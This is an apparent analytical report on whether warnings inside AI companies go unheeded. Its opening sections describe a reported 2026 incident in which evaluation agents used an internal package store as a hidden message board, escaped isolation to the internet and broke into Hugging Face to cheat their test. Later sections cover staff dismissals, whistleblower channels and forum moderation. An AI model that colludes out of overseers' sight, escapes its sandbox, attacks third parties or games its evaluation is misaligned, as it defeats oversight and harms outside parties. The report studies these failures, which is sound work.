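In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and each was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from agents working on other tasks. Instead, they used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

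Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
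| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, fixed some flaws, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
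| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Stopped the tests and, the next day, linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |

By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

#### Whether anyone escalated the signs

The company doesn't say whom the team told in late May, if anyone, or in what words. According to its technical report, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July. They may never have heard about the board, or may have heard about it without understanding what it meant. Two groups of staff had seen the board by then, but the people who decided to resume testing were unaware of it or its significance.

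OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weaknesses in how the company responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the incident. It says that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have". Only "should" implies fault, so the company criticised itself more mildly in the technical report, even though it had plenty of time to choose its words in both documents.

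Part of the explanation may be what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The agents were using the board during training runs in May, but the June alert concerned a cybersecurity test, so different teams may each have seen part of the problem. People may also have grown used to agents misbehaving. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, as common in both training and testing, so an agent leaving notes for other agents could have looked like one more example. The June alert was also ambiguous, because scanning a network is suspicious in most software but fairly natural for an agent told to hack something.

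None of this is evidence about tone. The team in May could have sent a hint that nobody noticed, a blunt message that somebody ignored, or no message at all. The decision on 27 June is a little clearer. The responders had worked out that agents were using a message board, and somebody who understood this judged that the test could continue, so the failure that day was at least partly one of judgment.

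#### Pressure to release on time

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that two employees e-mailed senior executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the New York Times description reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the executives replied that the tests needed to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

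The two employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. OpenAI had tools that read models' written reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour, but it says they weren't running on the tests involved in the attack. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate what monitoring could have done in the spring, since OpenAI improved its tools after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

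The e-mails are not public, so we can't judge their tone. According to the newspaper, the executives' reply was about the schedule. They didn't say the warning was unclear or offensive, or that the monitoring was adequate. This fits the view that power and incentives matter more than tone, and a politer or blunter e-mail would not have moved the release date.

The employees spoke anonymously, and we don't know what monitoring they had asked for or what it would have cost. The research model behind most of the attack was never intended for release, so a deadline to release it can't explain why its tests continued. Executives may have wanted all testing to go faster, but nobody has shown that this influenced the on-call staff on 27 June.

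*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises more of the newspaper's article in Chinese. Current employees and outside security researchers described the exchange as typical of the company. Employees also said that its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, isn't deeply involved. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its AI development. The channels may well deliver warnings, since the two employees reached the right people without any trouble, but their warning made no difference.

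David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn and criticised the company's whole approach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's description fits both the flattering model and the Hugging Face attack, since in each case OpenAI fixed its procedures after the damage was done. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model within days, but it couldn't undo a break-in at another company.

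#### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, can't tell us much about how staff handled the warnings. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether the company's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the incident or whether its planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the sightings in May and June. They also hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before it came out, so they could not confirm its contents.

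Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company responsible for the incident chose the investigators and decided what they could see. They acknowledge there could be legitimate reasons for limiting such a large task to a short period. Oddly, as a result, we know far more about what the agents wrote than what employees wrote. OpenAI has published an agent's private reasoning on hacking another company's server ("Bingo"), but not what its staff said when they first saw the message board.

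#### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's announced remedies deal with who must act. The company is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

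The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which NASA failed to do before the Challenger launch. On 27 June the responders had already established that the agents' activity was real. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the alert counted as one of the most serious.

The rule will also lead to unnecessary pauses. If a pause loses one day's work and a break-in does as much damage as losing 200, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 200 and the pause would prevent it. Few on-call engineers would comfortably stop an important test at those odds unless a rule required it. A rule also makes tone less important, since a nervous junior engineer can pause the test without accusing anyone of recklessness.

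OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs, and could publish the messages from late May with the names removed. If the messages contain only a passing remark about agents leaving each other notes, the company should teach people to be more direct. If somebody asked for the run to stop and a manager refused, better wording is unlikely to fix the problem, and the new rules on who can stop a test are more relevant. If nobody sent a message, the company needs to find out whether the team was afraid, busy or unworried.

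### Objections to the pace of development

By November 2026, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Researchers had found no technical way to control these models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

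In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model in order to improve security.

#### Whether leaders heard the concern

Employees had already raised the same concern publicly. In July, staff at the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By September, Fortune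 (2026) put the total at more than 1,300.

About 24% of the signatories on that copy of the petition were anonymous, compared with nearly half of those on the 2024 letter about the right to warn. The petition was probably safer to support, because it asked governments to act and some senior people signed it too, so the lower share may not mean that employees had become less afraid.

The companies' leaders have said much the same as their employees. Altman spoke in July of the "need" to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to pace itself. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that after Anthropic went public in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe.

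Both companies also took steps to pause training, partly in response to the petition, according to Fortune. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Wright thinks the profit motive has so far outweighed any large-scale effort to slow down, and points out that both companies have kept training more powerful systems.

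#### What they disagree about

If leaders have heard the concern and say they share it, the remaining dispute must be about what to do. One question is whether keeping a powerful model inside the company helps. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's reply on this point, because the model mainly responsible had never been released. Employees who want to withhold models from the public may therefore be asking for too little. Those who want to stop training are more consistent if they think nobody can control the models.

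People can also agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to take it. Suppose everyone at a company thinks the next model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. An executive who considers the accident ten times as bad as success would be good will want to go ahead, since 0.95 is more than 0.05 × 10. A researcher who considers it a hundred times as bad will want to stop, since 0.95 is less than 0.05 × 100. They could discuss it at length in good faith and both keep their positions.

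Competition makes agreement even harder. Suppose two companies would each gain 8 if both slowed down and 4 if neither did, while a company that raced ahead alone would gain 9 and leave the other with 2. Each company is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 4 instead of 8. An executive in that position might fully believe an employee's warning and still not slow down alone. This would explain why both employees and executives have asked for rules that bind everyone. An executive who never wanted to slow down could also use this argument as an excuse.

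The complaint that executives are out of touch is the main reason to think communication might still be part of the problem. Perhaps warnings lose force as they pass through several layers of management. But an employee who loses an argument may also conclude that the other side can't have understood it. Mills reports how employees feel but doesn't quote the objections they raised with executives. People who talk to a journalist about an internal dispute are also likely to be unhappier than their colleagues, and these sources spoke weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

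The companies could find out which explanation is right by asking executives and safety researchers to write down separately how likely they think a serious accident is, how bad it would be, and how they think the other group would answer. If the executives can't predict the researchers' answers, they haven't understood the researchers' views, and different wording or a more direct channel might help. If they predict the answers correctly and still disagree, the researchers need better evidence or more power over the decision.

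### In which cases tone could be a cause

The table lists the sightings of the message board and the e-mails about monitoring as separate warnings because they seem to have failed for different reasons.

| Warning | Did it reach the people who decided? | Is the wording public? | What seems to have gone wrong | Evidence that tone was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o felt slightly off | Yes | One word and a paraphrase | The company trusted the numbers more | Weak: the warning may have been too vague |
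| Message board seen in late May | Apparently not by 5 July | No | Poor escalation | None either way |
| Alert on 27 June | Yes, the on-call staff | No | They judged that the test could continue | None |
| E-mails about monitoring | Yes, senior executives | Only a paraphrase | Executives put the schedule first | None |
| Objections to the pace of development | Yes | The petition and some public statements, but not the internal objections | Disagreement about risk, cost and competition | None, beyond the claim that executives are out of touch |

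Only the GPT-4o case gives any evidence that tone caused a warning to be missed or overruled. The testers in that case were too indirect, but they may have been vague because they didn't know what was wrong.

Most of these warnings resemble Thiokol's first recommendation, which managers overruled, more than the soft warning on the Air Florida flight. That may be partly because clear warnings are more likely to become public. An employee who e-mails a clear warning to senior executives can show it to a journalist if the warning turns out to be right, but one who hinted at a problem in a meeting, or said nothing after a colleague got a harsh reply, leaves no record. The public cases could therefore make tone look less important than it is.

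## How AI companies treat employees who disagree

Employees decide whether to report a problem partly by watching what happened to the last person who did. They often don't learn why a colleague was dismissed, so a company can silence people without meaning to. In several well-known disputes at AI companies, the employer said it objected to an e-mail, a leak or a breach of security rules, while the employee said it really objected to the disagreement.

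### Google in 2020

In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had started reviewing research papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or classifying people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

One of the papers was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from real challenges. But according to Reuters, a draft had warned that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, while the published version said they could promote accurate information and fairness.

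That changes the content, because a reader of the second version would not learn about the danger. A company that wants to edit only a paper's tone could ask someone to list the claims in each version and check that the lists match.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the same month. Google had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take its employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also e-mailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and advising them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference".

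Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation. It said she should leave sooner than she had proposed, because parts of the e-mail to the group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". She said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper for review only a day before its deadline, and that it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice.

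The journalist Casey Newton published the e-mail, so outsiders can judge its tone. It is angry, but it makes complaints that Google could have checked, including that feedback on her paper had reached her through a confidential document. Google said the e-mail affected when she left. We can't tell whether a calmer one would have saved her job, because the dispute about the paper and her conditions for staying became critical in the same few days.

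More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the affair had caused. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the ethics team's other leader, who had been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had copied confidential documents out of the company. It also promised to improve its review of research, but by then junior researchers had seen both of the team's leaders lose their jobs within three months.

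### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was developing ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He wrote a memo calling the company's protection against theft by foreign spies "egregiously insufficient", and shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. A few weeks later, a major security incident prompted him to share it with board members too. He says the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

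OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had only shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document. He also says OpenAI told him that his memo was the reason it dismissed him rather than just warning him. OpenAI told The New York Times in July that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

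Both sides could be partly right, since the document may have started the investigation and annoyance about the memo may have made the punishment harsher. "Unconstructive" sounds like a complaint about tone. The memo isn't public, but the words Aschenbrenner quotes from it are forceful and criticise the company's security rather than a colleague.

That summer, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. What he described resembles the review at Google, though it is one person's account and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

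Another dispute followed in early 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed a plan to offer AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. In September, all three had posted publicly about safety concerns or in favour of slowing AI development.

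The investigation reportedly began after a press article that month described how the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

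The three deny leaking to the press or giving anyone outside the company confidential information. Each describes being given a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason given was the way he had communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
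- Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. According to the letter the three published, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

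On 9 October, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it had fired of a breach of trust and said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised their safety work and agreed with their recommendations, which included bringing outside assessors into the company.

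OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three employees mishandled. It may have good reasons, since an explanation could expose private matters or the information itself. The company also had reason to worry about security, because police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. But a company that wanted to get rid of three critics would probably be just as vague.

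#### What "the way I communicated" could mean

If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. The objection may have had little to do with tone as the first section defines it.

| Possible objection | Is it about tone? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| He revealed details of a model's design | No | The messages, or a list of the facts that METR received |
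| He used a forbidden channel | No | A dated rule about channels |
| He spoke to METR too often or without permission | No | His managers' instructions |
| He was too frank about OpenAI's failings | Partly | The messages, compared with what METR needed to know |
| He was rude about colleagues | Yes | The messages |

Nobody accuses him of rudeness in the published accounts. The objection to frankness is the most worrying for error correction, because an investigator needs to hear about a company's failings. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR, so outsiders have only Korbak's word that this was the reason.

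Outsiders also can't read the messages. Some may have disappeared, OpenAI regards the information as sensitive, and METR declined to comment. Even reading them might not be enough, because an outsider may not know which technical details were secret or what METR had already learned from someone else.

It would be easier to check whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its internal policies clear, but the three fired researchers write in their letter that the policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation of the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI could publish the relevant rules with the dates they took effect, which shouldn't reveal anything about its models.

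Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of leakers would use disappearing messages, and that 50% of people who just want to talk frankly to a friend at another organisation would too. If the chance that someone was leaking was 20% beforehand, finding disappearing messages raises it only to about 29%. People who work on security may also use them out of habit.

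The fact that all three dismissed employees were outspoken does not prove retaliation either. Suppose 30 people at a company have broken a rule about information, and ten of them are outspoken about safety. If the company dismissed three of the 30 at random, there would be only a 3% chance that all three were outspoken. But suppose it was looking for a leak and examined only the 12 who regularly talked to outside safety groups, nine of whom were outspoken. If it dismissed three of those 12 at random, the chance would be 38%. The company would need to show how it had treated quieter people who broke the same rules.

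Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to request part of this information. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

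#### Whether their colleagues became afraid

The three dismissed employees write that communications about their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that were previously "an integral part of working at OpenAI". They are now outside the company and in a dispute with it. They presumably still have friends there, but they have published no survey or count of how many employees are afraid.

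The claim is plausible, partly because the reasons given were so vague. If OpenAI had told staff that it dismissed somebody for sending design details to an outsider, staff could avoid doing that and keep talking to METR. A researcher who hears only that someone communicated in the wrong way has to guess what they did, and the safest response is to say less about everything. Wang went further, writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

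In its memo, OpenAI also told staff that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. This may reassure employees who already trust the company, but employees who don't trust it can't check whether it's true. The company could help more by describing several messages that employees may send to an outside evaluator and several that they may not, and by explaining whom to ask about the rest. It could also promote someone who had opposed a release, which would be harder to fake than a memo.

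Employees who are afraid may soften their warnings before they stop giving them, and the company would then get more warnings like the one that GPT-4o felt slightly off. Some may also take their concerns outside the company. Axios found many insiders willing to talk in November, which suggests the dismissals hadn't silenced everyone.

METR could help measure any chilling effect by counting how often OpenAI staff contacted it unprompted before and after October. A fall would be ambiguous, because some employees might be following legitimate rules more carefully. If staff still reported facts about safety tests but stopped discussing model designs, the fall would look more like compliance than fear.

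### Disagreement inside Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, according to several former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Dario Amodei has said he speaks to the whole company every two weeks and answers questions. Employees can challenge him then, though someone with a half-formed doubt may not want to raise it in front of everyone.

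Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role in 2022 and 2023, when there were about forty people in the office. In Vendrov (2026), *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, he recalls thinking that the leaders were "very responsive to criticism". Yet he kept quiet about his doubts about the company's main approach to making AI safe, which was to train helpful, honest and harmless assistants. He couldn't see how it would work for much more capable systems.

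He doesn't attribute this to fear. His colleagues were brilliant, the company was testing its ideas, and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much. In December he still felt the work wasn't what mattered, but he "can't win any of the arguments". He concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. This is very close to one of the beliefs Detert and Edmondson identified, that people need solid data or a solution before they speak.

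Losing an argument to a brilliant colleague is weak evidence of being wrong. Suppose a persuasive colleague wins 90% of arguments when right and 70% when wrong. If you thought there was a 50% chance that the colleague was right, losing the argument should raise that only to 56%. A team that keeps only the doubts that survive debate will therefore discard some correct ones, even if everyone is courteous.

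Vendrov also recalls a lunch at which somebody said they were all there because they feared AI could destroy humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. The others weren't hostile, but they didn't ask the teammate to say more. When Vendrov told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do both.

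He eventually shared his doubts in late-night conversations with people outside the company whom he had never met. He considered reporting one of these conversations to Anthropic's security staff, but decided that he had shared only general thoughts and nothing confidential. An investigator looking through his phone might have found it hard to tell the two apart. A company that wants fewer such conversations with outsiders could make it easier for employees to discuss their doubts with colleagues.

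Vendrov warns that he is describing one junior employee's experience, recalled with a bias towards emotional moments, and not what Anthropic is like. He might have kept the same doubts to himself anywhere. Still, his account is useful evidence that leaders who respond well to criticism may miss much of it. He had decided that his doubts weren't good enough to raise, so leaders had no chance to respond to them.

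Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Size alone would make its leaders less responsive. A chief executive who spends five hours a week answering criticism has seven and a half minutes for each of forty people, but less than four seconds for each of 5,000. At that size, most employees' experience of disagreeing will depend on their manager.

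### Whether formal channels make tone matter less

A formal channel might protect a tactless critic, because someone has to consider the complaint even if the critic's boss is offended. It could also help a timid critic who would never interrupt a meeting.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers worries about AI safety, the law and company rules. It prohibits harassing or retaliating against employees who raise concerns, and recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (OpenAI, 2026). Employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous hotline since April 2024. OpenAI cited the hotline that June in response to the open letter about the right to warn, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

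The policy has limits that matter to the October dispute. Employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The agencies OpenAI names in its announcement are all government bodies, whereas Korbak was talking to a nonprofit. If he revealed nothing secret, the ban on retaliation ought to protect him, but OpenAI says it dismissed him for mishandling information, not for raising concerns. A ban on retaliation therefore does little unless someone independent can determine the real reason for a dismissal.

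Who handles the reports may also be a problem. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams deal with potential violations, and some issues may go to a board committee. An employee who has read that the security team asked three researchers to unlock their phones might hesitate to send that team a complaint, even through an anonymous line.

Anonymity makes tone less risky for the speaker, but it has drawbacks. If only four people know what is in the training data, a manager can easily guess who reported the leaked questions. An anonymous critic also can't rely on their reputation, which helped persuade managers in the American studies of direct suggestions. The report should probably include the evidence itself, such as the list of the 40 questions, so that nobody has to trust the writer.

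In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI, compared seven companies in its AI Safety Index. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after journalists revealed the restrictive agreements it asked departing employees to sign. Anthropic received the best overall grade but had not yet published its own. Publishing a policy lets employees and outsiders point out gaps in it, but a rating based on published documents can't show whether employees use the policy to raise concerns or what happens to those who do.

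#### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a more elaborate procedure for employees who disagree with one of its technical positions. In outline:

1. The employee writes down the agency's position, why it is wrong and what could happen if the agency keeps it.
2. A senior manager appoints a small panel to review the disagreement, including someone whom the employee has proposed.
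3. The panel reports, and the manager gives a written decision.
4. The employee can appeal to a more senior official.

The first step makes the criticism direct because the employee has to state the problem and its consequences. The second step means that an offended boss isn't the only judge. Blunt and diplomatic engineers would have to supply much the same information, so the procedure should reduce the effect of tone, though panel members may still be kinder to a colleague they like.

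Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the NRC's procedure in 2013 to argue that new information about earthquakes meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The NRC rejected his view in 2014, including on appeal. The case shows that the procedure can produce a hearing and a reasoned answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer was right. The process also took more than a year, so an AI company would need a much faster version to handle an objection to a release due within days.

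In 2016, seven of the NRC's electrical engineers went outside the procedure and filed a petition as private citizens, asking the agency to make nuclear plants correct a fault in their power systems or shut down. They may have lost faith in the internal channels, or just thought a public petition would get a quicker answer.

Employees there also still fear retaliation. In a 2018 internal study of reprisal and chilling effects, the NRC described employees who believed that managers had held a formal disagreement against them. Such beliefs don't prove retaliation, because someone who was going to get a poor appraisal anyway may blame it on the disagreement. To check, the agency could compare these employees' appraisals before and after they objected with those of similar colleagues over the same period. But even a mistaken belief can discourage others from filing disagreements.

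The NRC's non-concurrence process may suit AI companies better. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to endorse it and attach their reasons, which managers must answer. At an AI company, a reviewer could attach a page about the 40 leaked questions to the release memo, and the executive who approved the release would have to reply on the same document. The reviewer wouldn't need to win an argument or raise their voice, and neither side could later claim that nobody had mentioned the problem.

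Formal channels can't replace ordinary conversation, however, because people will use them for only a few of the flaws they notice. In the first section's invented example, the soft team fixed 24 of every 100 errors. If its members had sent five of the 100 through a formal channel that led to a fix 80% of the time, and handled the other 95 as before, the team would have fixed about 27. This small improvement would be worthwhile if the five included the flawed test that would otherwise have led to a dangerous release.

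## Blunt criticism in AI safety research groups and forums

AI companies keep most of their arguments about tone private, but AI safety researchers also criticise one another's work in public, mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can read the exact words and what critics and authors later said about them. One of the longest disputes ended on 22 August 2025, when Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, banned Said Achmiz for three years.

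### The ban on Said Achmiz

Habryka says in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he spent about 100 hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. Still, he credits Achmiz with helping to protect the site from the mutual flattery of professional groups, and says he was much slower to impose a ban because of Achmiz's work on related websites.

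Habryka complained mainly about ambiguity. In his account, Achmiz would ask a question that seemed to accuse the author of negligence, reject the answer as inadequate, and then deny having judged anyone. Authors couldn't defend themselves against a judgment he denied making. Habryka thought he could have coped with open disdain.

One of his examples is a 2018 comment on Benjamin Hoffman's essay about teaching. Achmiz quoted two passages from the essay and added only "Hm." Davis explains the objection in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*: Hoffman wanted teaching to connect with ordinary life but cited the skills in time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories. The objection is reasonable, but readers had to work it out for themselves. Achmiz could have stated it in one more sentence without being any warmer.

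Achmiz points out that he later wrote almost 6,000 words of explanation in the same discussion. Habryka publicly called one of those comments great, and also told Hoffman privately that, on balance, he would have preferred Achmiz not to comment at all.

Davis argues that a pointed question is better than an open accusation. When an author mentioned "really awful real-world cases" of something, Achmiz asked for examples. "I think you're bluffing" would have been franker, but the author might not have been bluffing. Davis also doubts that LessWrong allows open contempt, because Habryka threatened bans for it after Davis wrote of "pathetic cry-bullying". But Achmiz could also have stated the doubt without accusing anyone, by writing, "I doubt this happens often. Can you give an example?"

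#### Punishing veiled insults

Habryka justifies a severe penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. If moderators catch an offence only some of the time, deterring it requires:

penalty > benefit to the offender ÷ chance of being caught

If a veiled insult is worth 1 to the person who makes it and moderators catch one in ten, the penalty must be more than 10 to deter it. But moderators will sometimes punish innocent people. If they mistake 1% of sincere questions for veiled insults, anyone who asks a sincere question faces an expected penalty of more than 0.1. That could be enough to stop people asking, since most of the benefit of exposing an error goes to other readers.

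The moderators had first tried milder measures, warning Achmiz in 2018 and limiting him in 2023 to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka says Achmiz improved for a few months and then went back to calling for censure of authors who blocked him. Achmiz denies calling for any censure, and says the moderators could have tried explicit rules, an ignore button or sections with different standards.

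Raymond Arnold, another moderator, recalled that Achmiz refused to change his general style but offered to follow particular rules, which worked to some extent for a while. Managers with a similar employee might have more success with "When you ask for an example, say which claim you doubt and why" than with "Be less hostile".

### Whether Achmiz drove authors away

Habryka wrote that many top authors cited Achmiz as one of their main reasons for not wanting to post or comment. Two months earlier, he had named several people he believed Achmiz had discouraged, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, and added "dozens of others". Davis and others compared such claims with what authors themselves had said.

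| Author | What they said |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong specifically because of Achmiz |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if Achmiz left |
| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions very off-putting in 2023; a year later, had liked some of his comments and remembered no recent bad ones |
| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion and remembered no personal experience of him |
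| Jacob Falkovich | Said in 2018 that his negative impression had become positive |
| Benjamin Hoffman | Found him annoying and rude, but denied leaving because of him |

Habryka replied that he had discussed Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019. Alexander didn't remember the conversation but said he trusted Habryka.

Several authors in the table disliked Achmiz's comments, but only Sabien clearly says they stopped him from posting something. Others may have held back too. Arnold reported in 2023 that he could recall seven complaints from established users outside the moderation team. One of these users blamed Achmiz for their departure, and three or four said they took part less because of a pattern he exemplified. Outsiders can't check private complaints, but people who find a critic intimidating have good reason to complain privately.

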